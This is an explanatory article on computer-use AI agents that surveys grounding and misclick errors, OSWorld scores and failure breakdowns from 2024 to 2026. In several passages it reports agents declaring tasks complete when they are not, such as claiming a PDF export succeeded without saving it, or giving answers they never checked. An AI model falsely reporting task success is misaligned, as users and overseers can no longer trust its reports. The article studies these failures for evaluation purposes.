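# The decline of grounding and misclick errors in computer-use agents

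## How a computer-use agent clicks, and how a click goes wrong

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. It receives a request in ordinary language, such as "save this report as a PDF", processes a screenshot, and issues clicks and keystrokes until it marks the task as finished. Its core is a vision-language model, a neural network that takes in images and text and produces text. Developers build such agents because many programs offer some functions only through buttons and menus, with no separate interface for other software.

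In 2024, the most visible fault of computer-use agents was clicking in the wrong place. By 2026, other faults came first in most published breakdowns of their failures. It is hard to tell whether the agents now click better, because a click is the last step of a longer process and several faults can produce the same wrong click.

### One step through the loop

For example, an agent might have a report open in an editor on a screen 1,920 pixels wide and 1,080 high. Two buttons are side by side near the top right corner. "Export" writes a PDF, and "Export as template" saves the layout for reuse. The agent needs to click "Export" to fulfill the user's request.

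The software around the model takes a screenshot and passes it to the model with the request and some history. The amount of history varies. *OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026), which tested nine models, supplied the three most recent steps and their screenshots along with the current screenshot. The model then chooses an action, often after writing a line or two of reasoning, such as that the text is finished and should now be exported. It chooses the "Export" button and outputs the button's position as two numbers, 1540 and 55, counted in pixels from the top left corner. This last step, finding the place on the screen that corresponds to a control the agent has decided to use, is called grounding.

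Some agents use two models. A planner decides the next step and describes the control in words, and a grounding model turns the description into coordinates. The *OSWorld* benchmark's website describes a common pairing, in which a general model from OpenAI's GPT family does the planning and a more specialised model does the grounding. An agent with only one model may never write down the name of the control, which makes a wrong click harder to diagnose.

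Execution is the simple part. *OSWORLD* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces an environment for testing agents. In it, the model writes a line of Python code such as click(1540, 55), and a software library simulates the mouse movement and press. The software then takes a new screenshot, and the cycle repeats until the agent declares the task done or impossible, or runs out of steps. The recorded sequence of screenshots, reasoning and actions in one attempt is called a trajectory.

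Xie and colleagues describe the cycle as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of an agent acting on a system whose full state it cannot see. At step t the agent receives an observation o_t and issues an action a_t. The machine moves from state s_t to state s_{t+1}, and the agent receives a new observation o_{t+1}. The agent's limited view matters in practice because a saved file and an unsaved one may differ on screen by a single character in the title bar, as Pillai, Nayak and Chen (2026) point out in *Desktop-Delta Bench*. They add that the screenshot after an action can come too early to show the effect, or can show an unrelated change, such as a notification. An agent can therefore misjudge even a good click.

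### Ways of pointing

The coordinates (1540, 55) are in raw pixels, so they are correct for only one screenshot size. If the software halves the screenshot's width and height before the model sees it, the same button sits at about (770, 28), and the software has to double the model's coordinates before it clicks.

Normalised coordinates remove that dependence by giving the position as a fraction of the width and height. On a scale from 0 to 1 the "Export" button is at about (0.802, 0.051), and on a scale from 0 to 1000 it is at (802, 51). Pillai and colleagues store both raw pixels and 0-to-1 values, since their recordings come from screens of four different sizes. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (NorthCUA Team, 2026) used the 0-to-1000 scale for one of its two grounding tests. Rounding to whole units on that scale loses little precision, since one unit is just under two pixels of the example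 screen's width.

Other methods don't require the model to produce coordinates. With Set-of-Mark prompting, software draws a numbered box around each control it has detected. If the model outputs "14", the software clicks the middle of box 14. Alternatively, the agent can read the accessibility tree, the operating system's text listing of on-screen controls with their names and positions. An entry might list a button called "Export" with its left edge at 1500, its top edge at 40, a width of 80 and a height of 30. The agent picks the entry, and the button's centre works out to (1540, 55).

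With marks or a tree, a model mostly doesn't have to estimate where to click, but it can still pick the wrong number or entry, and both methods fail when the list is incomplete. Xie and colleagues found in 2024 that both could help or mislead an agent, depending on the model. Shen and colleagues ran their main experiments on screenshots alone, because the tree's information varies by platform and application and is sometimes missing. They describe a wider move toward using only screenshots. This shift complicates any comparison over time, because agents that take positions from a tree and agents that estimate them from a screenshot face different risks of missing the target.

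### Different faults, same wrong click

The term "grounding error" covers both element-selection errors and coordinate errors. In an element-selection error, the agent picks the wrong control and clicks it accurately. For example, it mistakes "Export as template" for "Export" and clicks the centre of that button. In a coordinate error, the agent picks the right control but gives a point outside it. If the right edge of "Export" is at x = 1580 and the agent outputs (1585, 55), the click lands in the narrow gap between the two buttons. Tests on still screenshots also count a point as correct if it falls inside the control's outline.

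Aiming errors and element-selection errors can be hard to tell apart. If the aim had been off by another ten pixels, the click would have landed on "Export as template", and the next screenshot would look exactly as it does after an element-selection error. The error category in Shen and colleagues' review includes clicks on "a nearby control", which could be either. An agent that misread the request and set out to export a template would also click the same spot, but that would be a planning error. Only the agent's written reasoning in the trajectory, if there is any, can distinguish these cases.

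A misclick is an executed click that lands on something other than the control the step called for, whatever the cause. Grounding errors cause misclicks, and so does delay. Suppose a banner opens across the top of the window while the model is computing, and pushes both buttons down by 60 pixels. The agent then outputs (1540, 55), which is right for the screenshot it received, but the click hits the banner. This is a stale click, meaning one that was aimed correctly for the last screenshot but misses because the screen has since changed.

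Chen and Wang (2026), in *One Step, Four Clocks*, isolated this fault by having agents click a moving balloon. In one run, the agent chose the correct position for the image it saw, but the click missed by 84 pixels. At the higher balloon speeds, clicking the balloon's latest observed position instead of the original one raised success from 0% to 100%, although the model took just as long to respond. Better recognition would not have helped, because the model had already identified the right object.

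Chen and Wang split each step into four events: the screen changes, an observation arrives, the agent's decision becomes final, and the application receives the action. The timing of these events helps identify what could have prevented a misclick. The agent could have corrected its aim if a newer screenshot was available before its decision became final, but if the button moved after that point, only faster delivery of the action would have helped. Some agents also issue several actions in one response. The NorthCUA Team's software allows this and runs the actions in order, which saves time, but the model has to choose later actions before it can see the results of earlier ones.

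Agents also fail in ways that involve no new misclick. In no-op repetition, the agent doesn't notice that a click had no effect and keeps clicking the same point. This can happen after the click that fell into the gap at (1585, 55), which leaves the screen unchanged. In premature termination, the agent declares a task finished before it is. For example, the agent clicks "Export" correctly and a dialog opens for the file name, but it reports success without pressing "Save", so no PDF is created.

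### OSWorld and its scores

Much of the evidence about these faults comes from OSWorld, a benchmark that Xie and colleagues released in April 2024. Its 369 tasks run on an Ubuntu Linux desktop and cover web browsing, email, office documents, image editing, programming and file management. Some tasks require several applications. Each task starts from a prepared machine state, and a script checks the final state, for instance whether the browser still holds Amazon's cookies. People completed 72.36% of the tasks, while the best model completed 12.24%. Xie and colleagues named grounding and poor knowledge of how to operate the software as the main difficulties.

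XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) reports fixes for about 300 problems in the benchmark, including websites that had changed or that blocked automated visitors, ambiguous instructions, and scripts that rejected valid solutions. The lab mostly changed the checking scripts rather than the tasks, to keep scores roughly comparable with earlier ones. It lets developers skip eight tasks that depend on Google Drive, so many later results cover 361 tasks. When the revised version appeared in July 2025, the best system scored 60.76%.

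Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which reproduces the official results, shows that scores had risen considerably by August 7, 2026. Intelligence-Indeed Agent, which can also act by writing code, scored highest at 90.2%. Among models without code actions or an accessibility tree, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 86.0%. Both scores are well above the human score, though that was measured on the original version of the tasks.

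The rise from 12.24% to 86.0% does not measure how much clicking improved. The 2024 experiments stopped each attempt after 15 steps, while the leading entries of 2026 had 100. The extra steps alone make a large difference. In Yutori's table, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores 42.9% with 15 steps and 62.9% with 100. A check of the final state also does not show how the agent got there. Dong (2026) points out in *OSWorld-Pro* that an agent that makes keyboard errors needs a different remedy from one that clicks imprecisely, and a pass or a fail does not distinguish them. Somebody has to examine the trajectories to tell them apart.

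### Failure share and click error rate

People who examine trajectories can measure misclicks by failure share, the fraction of failed tasks attributed to a given kind of error, or by click error rate, the fraction of all clicks that are misclicks. Reviews of failed runs usually report failure share, but a claim that agents have become better at clicking is about click error rate.

A hypothetical agent shows how far the two can diverge. It attempts 100 tasks with 20 clicks each, and 2% of its clicks miss. The table compares its results on these tasks, on harder tasks, and on the original tasks after it learns to undo most of its misclicks.

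| | First results | Harder tasks | Better recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Misclicks | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Click error rate | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Tasks failed through a misclick | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Tasks failed for other reasons | 10 | 50 | 10 |
| Failure share of misclicks | 50% | 17% | 17% |

In both cases, the share of failures caused by misclicks falls by two thirds, although the agent clicks no more accurately than before. On the harder tasks it fails more often for other reasons, and with better recovery it has become better at noticing its mistakes. The share can also rise when the agent clicks more accurately. If the agent halved its misclicks to 20 and these caused 5 tasks to fail, while better planning cut the other failures to 2, misclicks would account for 71% of failures at a click error rate of 1%.

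Assigning a cause to each failed run also adds some noise. A run may contain a misclick, a forgotten instruction and a premature stop, but a reviewer who records only one cause must choose among them. Reviewers who blame the first error will tend to attribute a larger share of failures to misclicks than reviewers who blame the last.

### How small error rates add up

Even a low miss rate can make a long task likely to fail. Suppose a task needs n clicks, each lands with probability p independently of the others, and the agent never recovers from a miss. The chance of completing the task is then at most p^n, and lower if the agent also makes other kinds of mistake. For 30 clicks, this upper limit is about 0.21 at 95% accuracy and 0.74 at 99%, so a gain of four percentage points per click more than triples it. For 300 clicks, it is about 0.05 even at 99% accuracy.

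Such lengths are realistic, although some steps are keystrokes or scrolls rather than clicks. Shen and colleagues give a human reference of 15.0 steps per task for OSWorld and 67.54 for their own benchmark. Pillai and colleagues report that agents make about 318 tool calls per task in OSWorld 2.0, a successor with longer tasks. A click error rate that hardly matters on the original OSWorld could cause many failures there.

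Real agents sometimes recover from a misclick, for example by closing the wrong dialog and trying again. If a click hits its target with probability p, and the agent notices and repairs a miss with probability r, then a step succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)(1 − r). For p = 0.95 and r = 0.5 this is 0.975, which gives a success rate of about 0.47 over 30 clicks, compared with 0.21 without recovery. Recovery matters even more on long tasks. At 99% accuracy over 300 clicks, the chance of success is at most about 0.74 for an agent that repairs nine misses in ten, compared with 0.05 for one that repairs none.

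The formula is a simplification. Repairs use up steps, and some misclicks, such as one that sends an email, cannot be repaired. Misses also cluster, because an agent that cannot hit a tiny icon will probably miss it again on the second try. If clicks never miss in half the tasks and land 90% of the time in the other half, average accuracy is 95%. Without any recovery, the agent could then complete about 52% of 30-click tasks, compared with 21% if every click had a 95% chance of landing.

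Even in its simple form, the formula shows why you cannot determine how accurately an agent clicks from its success score alone. A step survives with probability 0.99 if the agent hits 99% of its targets and repairs none of its misses, if it hits 98% and repairs half its misses, or if it hits 90% and repairs nine in ten. These three agents would have the same maximum success rate over any given number of clicks.

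## Failure breakdowns of agents from 2024 and 2025

Reviews of failed runs from 2024 and 2025 gave misclicks their reputation as the main obstacle for computer-use agents. Most of the agents reviewed completed less than half as many OSWorld tasks as the leading agents of 2026, so the results are outdated, but they remain the baseline for any claim that misclicks have declined.

### From a missed click to a failed task

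In the largest review, published with OSWorld, Xie and colleagues sampled 550 failed attempts by agents built on GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images. Inaccurate mouse clicks were the most common error, appearing in more than 75% of the failures. OSWorld has only 369 tasks, so the sample includes repeated attempts at the same task with different kinds of input. GPT-4V completed between 5% and 12% of the tasks, depending on the input.

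The comments in GPT-4V's code often described a detailed and correct plan even though the click missed its target. Xie and colleagues concluded that the agents planned well but executed badly. However, their figure counts every failed run that contained an inaccurate click, even if another fault caused the failure.

One missed click often led to more. The agent would adjust its aim, miss again and use up its 15 steps. A click on the wrong object could also open a pop-up or an unrelated program. The screen then no longer matched the agent's plan, and the agent lacked the knowledge of the software it needed to recover. In one run, the task was to find women's jerseys over $60 in Nike's online store. The agent miscalculated the position of a product category's picture, clicked the favourite button instead, and could not return to where it had been.

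Agents struggled with unexpected windows even when no misclick had opened them. Xie and colleagues took 28 tasks on which GPT-4V succeeded about half the time, then moved the application window, shrank it, or covered the screen with irrelevant programs. Performance fell by 60% to 80%. The agents could sometimes switch windows but failed to maximise the one they needed. Some of the damage after a misclick therefore came from poor recovery rather than poor aim.

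It was also hard to tell which failures were misclicks. In one task, the agent had to reduce a picture's brightness in GIMP, an image editor. Xie and colleagues present the run as an example of missing software knowledge, saying the agent did not know which menu to use, but a reviewer could reasonably call it a coordinate error. The published log shows the agent opening the "Colors" menu and naming the correct entry, "Brightness-Contrast". It then guessed the entry's position by assuming that menu entries are 28 pixels apart, and opened the "Shadows-Highlights" dialog instead. The agent cancelled that dialog, aimed one entry higher and got "Exposure", and later opened two more wrong dialogs.

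### Picking the wrong control from a list

*Agent S* (Agashe, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent in which GPT-4o chooses controls from a numbered accessibility tree. The agent's software adds any text it can read in the screenshot to the tree.

The team analysed the agent's failures on a sample of 65 OSWorld tasks. Of the 49 failed tasks, 17 (34.69%) had planning errors, 26 (53.06%) had grounding errors and 39 (79.59%) had execution errors. The percentages add up to more than 100% because one task could contain several errors.

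Agashe and colleagues recorded a grounding error when the target was visible and the agent reasoned correctly but chose the wrong element or point. The software could cause the agent to miss the right point because it clicked the centre of a control even when the task required another part. Execution errors included repeating an action, straying from the current subtask and moving on too late. An agent that repeatedly pressed the wrong button could therefore make both kinds of error. Office programs were especially difficult. The percentages imply that 12 of 16 failed office tasks involved grounding errors.

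The 53% says little about how well GPT-4o could aim, because it chose list entries rather than pixels.

Grounding errors already made up a smaller share of failures for web agents from 2024. *WebVoyager* (2024) sampled 300 tasks and labelled each failure by hand. It attributed 44.4% of failures to getting stuck during navigation, usually by running out of steps, 24.8% to visual grounding and 21.8% to hallucination, such as a plausible but wrong answer. Visual grounding was a broad category that included choosing a neighbouring element, misreading a mathematical formula and overlooking a small change between two screenshots.

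*AssistantBench* (2024) gives similar figures for two other web agents, SPA and SeeAct. Grounding accounted for 23.3% of SPA's errors and 18.2% of SeeAct's, while navigation accounted for 36.7% and 63.6%, so even in 2024 misclicks were not the leading cause of failure for every agent.

By April 2025, planning failures had overtaken grounding failures in at least one desktop agent. *Agent S2* (2025) describes this agent, a successor to Agent S that works from screenshots and sends each action to a specialised grounding tool. On a subset of OSWorld, its planning failures were the most frequent and its grounding failures relatively less common, in contrast to the earlier results for Agent S and OSWorld. Li, Hultquist and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Agent*, put the shares at about 41% for planning and 20.5% for grounding.

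### Correct plans, wrong coordinates

The clearest evidence of coordinate errors comes from two-part agents, whose planner names the target in writing. In *OSWorld-Human*, Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2026) analysed one such agent from 2025, GTA1, running it on 39 OSWorld tasks with a limit of 100 steps. GTA1's planner, OpenAI's o3 model, proposes several actions and selects one.

In 23% of the failures, the planner repeated a correct step while the grounding model kept giving wrong coordinates. There were 39 tasks in total, so this happened in nine at most. In one of them, the agent had to open a folder in the code editor Visual Studio Code. The planner correctly gave the instruction to click the blue "Open" button, but the grounding model never gave the right coordinates, and the agent failed after 100 steps.

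Another task was to make Bing the default search engine in Chrome. GTA1 got into ten loops, which wasted 72 of its 100 steps. In the longest, the planner tried to click the list of search engines, but the grounding model kept placing the click near the tab bar. The planner repeatedly noted that the list had not changed, and gave up after 18 steps. That loop took 27 minutes and cost $8.47.

Abhyankar and colleagues also looked at tasks that had failed after more than 50 steps, and report that the agent wasted 66% of the steps in those tasks in loops due to grounding errors. This is a share of steps, not a share of failures or a click error rate. Selecting only long failures makes loops more likely to appear, and a single control that the agent cannot hit can account for dozens of steps.

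The method of finding loops adds uncertainty. An automatic rule marked two consecutive steps as part of a loop if they matched on at least two of four criteria:

- The planner's text was similar.
- The text of the action was similar.
- The coordinates were within 50 pixels of each other.
- The screenshots were nearly identical.

None of these criteria requires a missed click, so an agent that kept clicking the correct button in a frozen program would also meet them. The 66% is better evidence of repetition than of misclicks. The agent recovered from 54% of the loops, abandoned its approach in 37%, and reached the step limit in 9%.

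Li and colleagues tested an agent on tasks with most of the planning already done. They randomly chose 20 tasks from a set of 130 OSWorld tasks that three leading open-source agents had all failed. A person demonstrated each task once, and GPT-4o turned the recording into written steps that described each control in detail, including its appearance and position on the screen. A grounding model, UI-TARS-1.5 7B, then had to find the controls.

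The agent completed 12 of the 20 tasks. For the eight failures, Li and colleagues describe four types of error but give no counts:

- *Grounding errors*: the model gave wrong coordinates in "many" of the failed tasks, even with detailed instructions.
- *Execution errors*: GPT-4o wrote faulty code for a correct action. This explained a small portion of the failures.
- *Verification errors*: the agent misjudged whether a step had worked.
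- *Backtracking errors*: the agent could not restore the screen after a mistake.

An agent that follows a human plan can make few planning errors, so grounding errors will make up a larger share of its failures than they would for an ordinary agent. The 12 successes suggest that planning had been a serious obstacle for the three earlier agents, one of which used a model from the same UI-TARS family. But they don't prove it, because the detailed descriptions also made the controls easier to find. Without the components that checked each step and undid mistakes, the agent completed only eight tasks.

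*OS-MAP* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sorts 416 desktop tasks by how much the agent has to decide. In the 25 simplest tasks, the user specifies each operation, so the agent mainly has to find the right control and act on it. People completed 96% of these tasks, and the best agent, UI-TARS-72B, completed 48%. GPT-4o completed 12% alone and 40% when a specialised model did the grounding.

These agents were bad at carrying out simple instructions, but accurate clicking alone would not have been enough. UI-TARS-72B's success rate fell to 14% when it had to plan for itself, and to 1% on tasks that required adapting to unexpected conditions. Chen and colleagues also examined representative failures of several agents. They don't report what share of failures came from grounding, but they found that even models trained on software interfaces struggled to locate controls without text, such as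 a green block.

Other reviews describe similar mistakes. In *AgentSynth* (2025), agents often chose the right target, such as the "Save" button or a browser tab, but missed it, sometimes clicking an advertisement instead, and then repeated the same click. *UI-CUBE* (2025) describes agents clicking the right day number in the wrong month of a calendar, or the blank space next to a date. Neither paper reports what share of failures these mistakes caused. *NaturalGAIA* (2025), which tested agents on phones, found that operational errors, a category that includes wrong coordinates but is broader than misclicks, were the largest category, at 19% to 30%, even with advanced models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5.

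### Coordinates that the software could not read

Sometimes an agent tried to click and failed to produce a click. Luo, Cobbley and colleagues (2025), in *DPO Learning with LLMs-Judge Signal for Computer Use Agents*, worked with UI-TARS-2B, a model small enough to run on a personal computer. The model generated ten candidate answers for each training example, and GPT-4o scored them from 0 to 100. The researchers then used preference training to make the model favour better answers over worse ones. This raised its success rate on OSWorld from 6.91% to 9.33% with a limit of 15 steps.

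The researchers inspected failed runs by hand and sorted them into three groups, but did not report how many fell into each. One group was actions that the software could not read. For example, the model gave a click position as "[19,60)", and the software returned an error when it tried to convert "[19" into a number. The model may have chosen the right target, but the mouse never moved, so this is not a misclick as defined here.

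In another group, the coordinates were readable but pointed to the wrong control or to empty space. In the third, the agent took an invalid or incorrect action and kept repeating it. A formatting mistake could therefore waste a whole run, just as a misclick could.

Larger models also had trouble with the required format. Chen and colleagues attribute around 15% of failures in OS-MAP to poor instruction following, which includes broken formatting and disallowed actions. For instance, Claude 3.7 Sonnet issued a command to open the file manager although it could only use mouse and keyboard actions. Counting such cases as interface errors gives a larger total than counting only misplaced clicks.

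Malformed coordinates have since become rare in at least one agent. *LLaDA-UI* (2026) analyses 1,849 steps by an intermediate version of a model on 116 phone tasks. The software could read 98.65% of the model's responses, and all 1,457 actions with coordinates had values in the valid range. Most of the remaining format errors occurred when the model put several actions in one response. Valid coordinates can still miss the target, and grounding on high-resolution screens remained one of this model's main weaknesses.

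### How large was the grounding share?

The reviews from this period do not support a single figure for grounding and misclick errors. The lower figures, from about 18% to 25%, come from reviews of the 2024 web agents, Agent S2, and GTA1. The higher ones, 53% for Agent S and more than 75% for GPT-4V, come from reviews that counted every failed run containing any such error, so the gap between 75% and the lower figures does not measure an improvement in clicking. All of these figures are still well above the 3.2% that *ElderBench* (2026) attributes to visual and action errors in a later phone agent.

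Most of the samples were also small. If the 49 failures of Agent S were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the share with grounding errors would run from about 39% to 67%. Instruction Agent gives no percentage, and its eight failures are too few to calculate a useful one.

Agashe and colleagues, Li and colleagues, and Luo and colleagues labelled the failures of agents they had built or trained themselves. They knew their systems well, but they had to decide whether to blame their own design or a model someone else had supplied. Li and colleagues, who used an existing grounding model, expected grounding errors to decrease as such models improved. Abhyankar and colleagues were more independent because they examined another team's agent.

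Weak models distort failure breakdowns in another way, because an early misclick can hide a planning error that would have come later. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks. Misclicks end 70 of them, and bad planning ends half of the remaining 30, so misclicks account for 70 of 85 failures, or 82%. If better grounding reduces the tasks lost to misclicks to 10, bad planning ends half of the remaining 90. Misclicks then account for 10 of 55 failures, or 18%, and planning accounts for the other 82%, even though the agent's planning has not changed.

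## Failure breakdowns published in 2026, and whether they compare

Several research teams published reviews of failed runs in 2026. Grounding errors accounted for 3% to 12% of failures when reviewers gave each run a single cause. The figures were higher when reviewers recorded every cause that applied, and on one set of web tasks grounding errors appeared in 70% of runs. Most of these figures are far below the 75% that Xie and colleagues reported for GPT-4V in 2024, but much of the gap comes from how the reviewers counted.

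### An audit of 150 failed runs

The most detailed of these reviews, *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, July 2026), audited 150 recorded runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures to find out what had gone wrong. OSWorld supplied 57 of the runs, and the other 93 came from four web benchmarks: WebArena, which tests agents on self-hosted shops and forums; VisualWebArena, whose tasks depend on images; WorkArena, which uses the business software ServiceNow; and AssistantBench, whose questions the agent must answer from the live web.

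The agents that Dong and colleagues audited are older than the audit. The web runs come from *AgentRewardBench*, which Lù and colleagues released in April 2025, so those agents date from spring 2025 or earlier. The OSWorld runs come from three agents with public results on the revised version of the benchmark, which XLANG Lab introduced on July 28, 2025. Dong and colleagues do not name any of the agents. The audit is therefore weak evidence about the leading models of August 2026, which completed more than 80% of OSWorld tasks in Yutori's table.

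Before looking for causes, the reviewers checked whether each run had really failed. Of the 150 verdicts, 23 were wrong, or 15.3% (95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%). In 16 cases, the agent had completed the task and the benchmark's script rejected a valid result. In the other seven, the task was impossible. In one OSWorld task, for example, the agent had to get the battery percentage on a virtual machine that reported no battery. For five more runs, the reviewers could not tell from the recording whether the verdict was right.

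OSWorld had 10 wrong verdicts among its 57 runs, even though XLANG Lab had already fixed about 300 problems. Wrong verdicts distort a failure breakdown because, when a successful run is marked as failed, a reviewer who trusts the verdict will look for a fatal mistake and could record a harmless misclick as the cause.

That left 122 genuine failures. The reviewers assigned each one the earliest failure that made the run unsuccessful, using nine categories in three groups.

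| Group | Cause | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Violating the task's instructions | 18 | 14.8% |
| Planning | Repeating a plan without finding an alternative | 20 | 16.4% |
| Planning | Relying on a feature that does not exist | 5 | 4.1% |
| Execution | Grounding error | 9 | 7.4% |
| Execution | Invalid or unavailable action | 6 | 4.9% |
| Execution | Losing earlier information | 2 | 1.6% |
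| Verification and feedback | No-op repetition | 36 | 29.5% |
| Verification and feedback | Premature termination | 8 | 6.6% |
| Verification and feedback | Missed or incorrect check | 4 | 3.3% |
| None of these | Other cause | 6 | 4.9% |
| None of these | Ambiguous | 8 | 6.6% |

Verification and feedback failures made up 39.3% of the total, planning failures 35.2%, and execution failures 13.9%. The grounding category, which covers both element-selection and coordinate errors, accounted for nine of the 122 cases, so the 95% confidence interval for its share runs from about 4% to 13%.

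No-op repetition was the largest category. In one WorkArena run, the agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page kept showing "No Results". Dong and colleagues classify a failure as no-op repetition when the agent has a workable plan but does not notice that its action did nothing. If the agent repeats itself because it cannot come up with another approach, they classify the failure as planning.

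Such distinctions are hard to apply. Two AI models, GPT-5.5 and a version of Claude Sonnet, each labelled all 150 runs, and they disagreed about the verdict or the cause in 74 of them. Two groups of people then labelled those 74 runs and 30 others. The final label for these 104 runs was the one both groups chose, or the result of a majority vote if they disagreed. The remaining 46 runs kept the label both models had given them.

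Cohen's kappa measures agreement on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. The two models had a kappa of 0.71 on whether a run had really failed, but only 0.41 on why. People also labelled 104 of the runs, which deliberately included all the disputed ones. On those runs, kappa was 0.59 between the human groups and 0.19 to 0.32 between the human groups and the models.

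Some of the nine grounding errors could therefore belong in other categories, and those categories could contain a few grounding errors. If all eight ambiguous cases were grounding errors, the share would rise to 17 of 122, or 13.9%.

### Two more reviews with one cause per failure

Xue, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Continual Learning for Environment Adaptation of Computer-Use Agents*, reached a similar figure with a different agent. They developed ACuRL, a method for training agents in unfamiliar software without human-made examples, and examined their best agent's failures by hand. That agent, a version of the small open-weight model Qwen3-VL-8B trained in five programs one after another, had an average success rate of 31.7% on tests in three office programs, an email client and two scientific programs.

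The reviewers gave each failure one root cause:

- Lack of knowledge or poor planning: 37%
- Premature termination: 30.4%
- Visual grounding errors: 11.9%
- Repeating an action that changed nothing: 11.5%
- Misunderstanding the task: 7.0%
- Other causes: 2.2%

These percentages match 270 failures, 32 of them grounding errors. The agent's success rates imply about the same number of failures on the 376 test tasks. As in the audit, the grounding category includes both choosing the wrong control and missing the right one. The result also shows that misclicks can make up a small share of failures even when an agent fails most of its tasks, as this one did.

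The lowest figure comes from *ElderBench*, which tested phone agents on requests collected from older adults. It examined all 63 failures of AutoGLM, an agent that completed 51.54% of the 130 tasks it attempted in live apps. Visual and action errors, which included misplaced taps and incorrectly structured actions, caused two failures. Misunderstanding the request or attempting something beyond the agent's capabilities caused 36, poor planning or losing track of progress caused 21, and false assumptions about the device caused four.

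The wording of the tasks partly explains this result. Many requests described a problem instead of an action, such as "The sound is too low, I cannot hear it." When the researchers rewrote 100 requests as clear commands, AutoGLM's successes rose from 37 to 61. If all the requests had been clearer, misunderstandings would have caused fewer of the failures, and misplaced taps would probably have caused a larger share. The estimate is also imprecise because it rests on only two cases, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 11%.

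### Reviews that record several causes

A review that assigns each failure a single cause misses any misclick that was not the main one. In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) instead recorded every type of error that contributed to a failure. They built a collection of 1,019 runs to test how well AI models can judge an agent's success. The agents, based on Claude, Gemini, Kimi and Qwen models, carried out tasks on websites, Android phones, Ubuntu and Windows. Annotators found that 579 runs had failed, and tagged 86% of these with reasoning-and-planning errors.

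The planning category is broad and includes premature termination and repetitive loops, which Dong and colleagues place under verification and feedback. If the audit had grouped its failures this way, planning would have accounted for 87 of 122 failures, or 71%, instead of 35%. Sun and colleagues also counted a run as a failure if the agent gave a correct answer without finding or checking it in the environment, and more accurate clicking would not have prevented those failures.

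OSReward classes inaccurate coordinates as "action errors", along with wrong keystrokes and invalid commands. It has no separate category for misclicks, and a run with a planning error could also contain a misclick. The 86% figure therefore shows that planning errors were widespread, but it puts no useful limit on how common misclicks were.

Choi, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough*, report much higher grounding figures. They studied whether screenshots from earlier runs help an agent, using OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. An AI judge labelled the failures and could assign several causes to each. Grounding errors appeared in 27.5% of OSWorld tasks. Three other types of error were more common:

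- *Cognitive failures*, such as pursuing the wrong goal or stopping too early, appeared in 82.6%.
- *Visual misunderstandings*, such as believing that a closed menu was open, appeared in 73.1%.
- *Hidden-operation failures*, in which the agent did not find a command behind a menu or shortcut, appeared in 67.1%.

The instructions to the judge define these figures as shares of all tasks, including successful ones. The agent succeeded on 18.3% of tasks, so grounding errors appeared in about 34% of its failures. This conversion is approximate because the judge also labelled partly completed tasks.

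The share of tasks with grounding errors depended on what the agent received as well as on the model. Adding full screenshots from earlier runs raised it from 27.5% to 36.1%, although the success rate rose slightly, to 20.4%. Choi and colleagues then built a memory system that supplied small cropped images and examples of how to recover from mistakes. With this system, the share fell to 22.5% and the success rate rose to 27.2%. These comparisons are more reliable than those between studies because the model, the tasks and the definition of a grounding error stayed the same.

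Grounding errors were the most common problem on 50 tasks from WebForge, a benchmark for browser agents, appearing in 70.0% of them. Choi and colleagues attribute this to dense pages with many small targets. GPT-5.4-mini completed only 2% of these tasks, so the result may not apply to stronger agents, but it shows that misclicks could still be the most frequent error in a 2026 breakdown.

*Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) collected failures from tasks that users made up. Users watched two anonymous agents attempt the same task and chose the better one. Of the 12 agents, GPT-4.1 completed the fewest tasks correctly (8.6%) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet the most (52.3%). The error analysis describes types of failure but doesn't count them. It treats misclicks and poor planning as common and expected, and gives more attention to forgetting information, guessing at missing details, and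 "fine-grained action failures".

This last group includes clicking something that is not interactive, scrolling badly, and adding text to a field instead of replacing what was there. Wang and colleagues place these mistakes between planning and grounding. If an agent mistakes a heading for a button and clicks it accurately, one reviewer might call this a grounding error and another a lack of knowledge about the software.

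### The figures together

The table lists the 2026 breakdowns, with the 2024 review of GPT-4V in the last row for comparison.

| Review | Agents | Sample | Counting rule | Grounding errors | Most common cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | Unnamed; web agents from April 2025 or earlier, OSWorld agents probably later | 122 failures | Earliest decisive cause | 7.4% | No-op repetition, 29.5% |
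| Xue and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-8B after ACuRL training | About 270 failures | One root cause | 11.9% | Knowledge and planning, 37% |
| *ElderBench* | AutoGLM (Phone-9B) | 63 failures | One primary cause | 3.2%, including invalid actions | Intent or capability limits, 57.1% |
| Sun and colleagues | Claude, Gemini, Kimi and Qwen models | 579 failures | Every contributing cause | No separate category | Reasoning and planning, 86% |
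| Choi and colleagues, OSWorld | GPT-5.4-mini | 316 tasks | Every cause, as a share of all tasks | 27.5% | Cognitive failure, 82.6% |
| Choi and colleagues, WebForge | GPT-5.4-mini | 50 tasks | Every cause, as a share of all tasks | 70.0% | Grounding error, 70.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | 12 agents, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 | Runs from user-written tasks | Description without counts | No figure | No figure |
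| Xie and colleagues, 2024 | GPT-4V | 550 failures | Any failure with an inaccurate click | Over 75% | Inaccurate clicks |

### Comparing the figures with 2024

The 2024 figure covers every failure that contained an inaccurate click, while the single-cause reviews counted only failures that they blamed on one.

For example, Choi and colleagues describe a run in which the agent had to stream a video in the media player VLC. The agent opened the correct dialog, misclicked the "Play" button, assumed the task was complete, and stopped. Under the 2024 rule, this is a failure with an inaccurate click. A reviewer looking for the earliest cause could also blame the click, but one looking for the root cause could choose premature termination, because the agent could have tried again if it had checked the result. Choi and colleagues' rule allows both labels.

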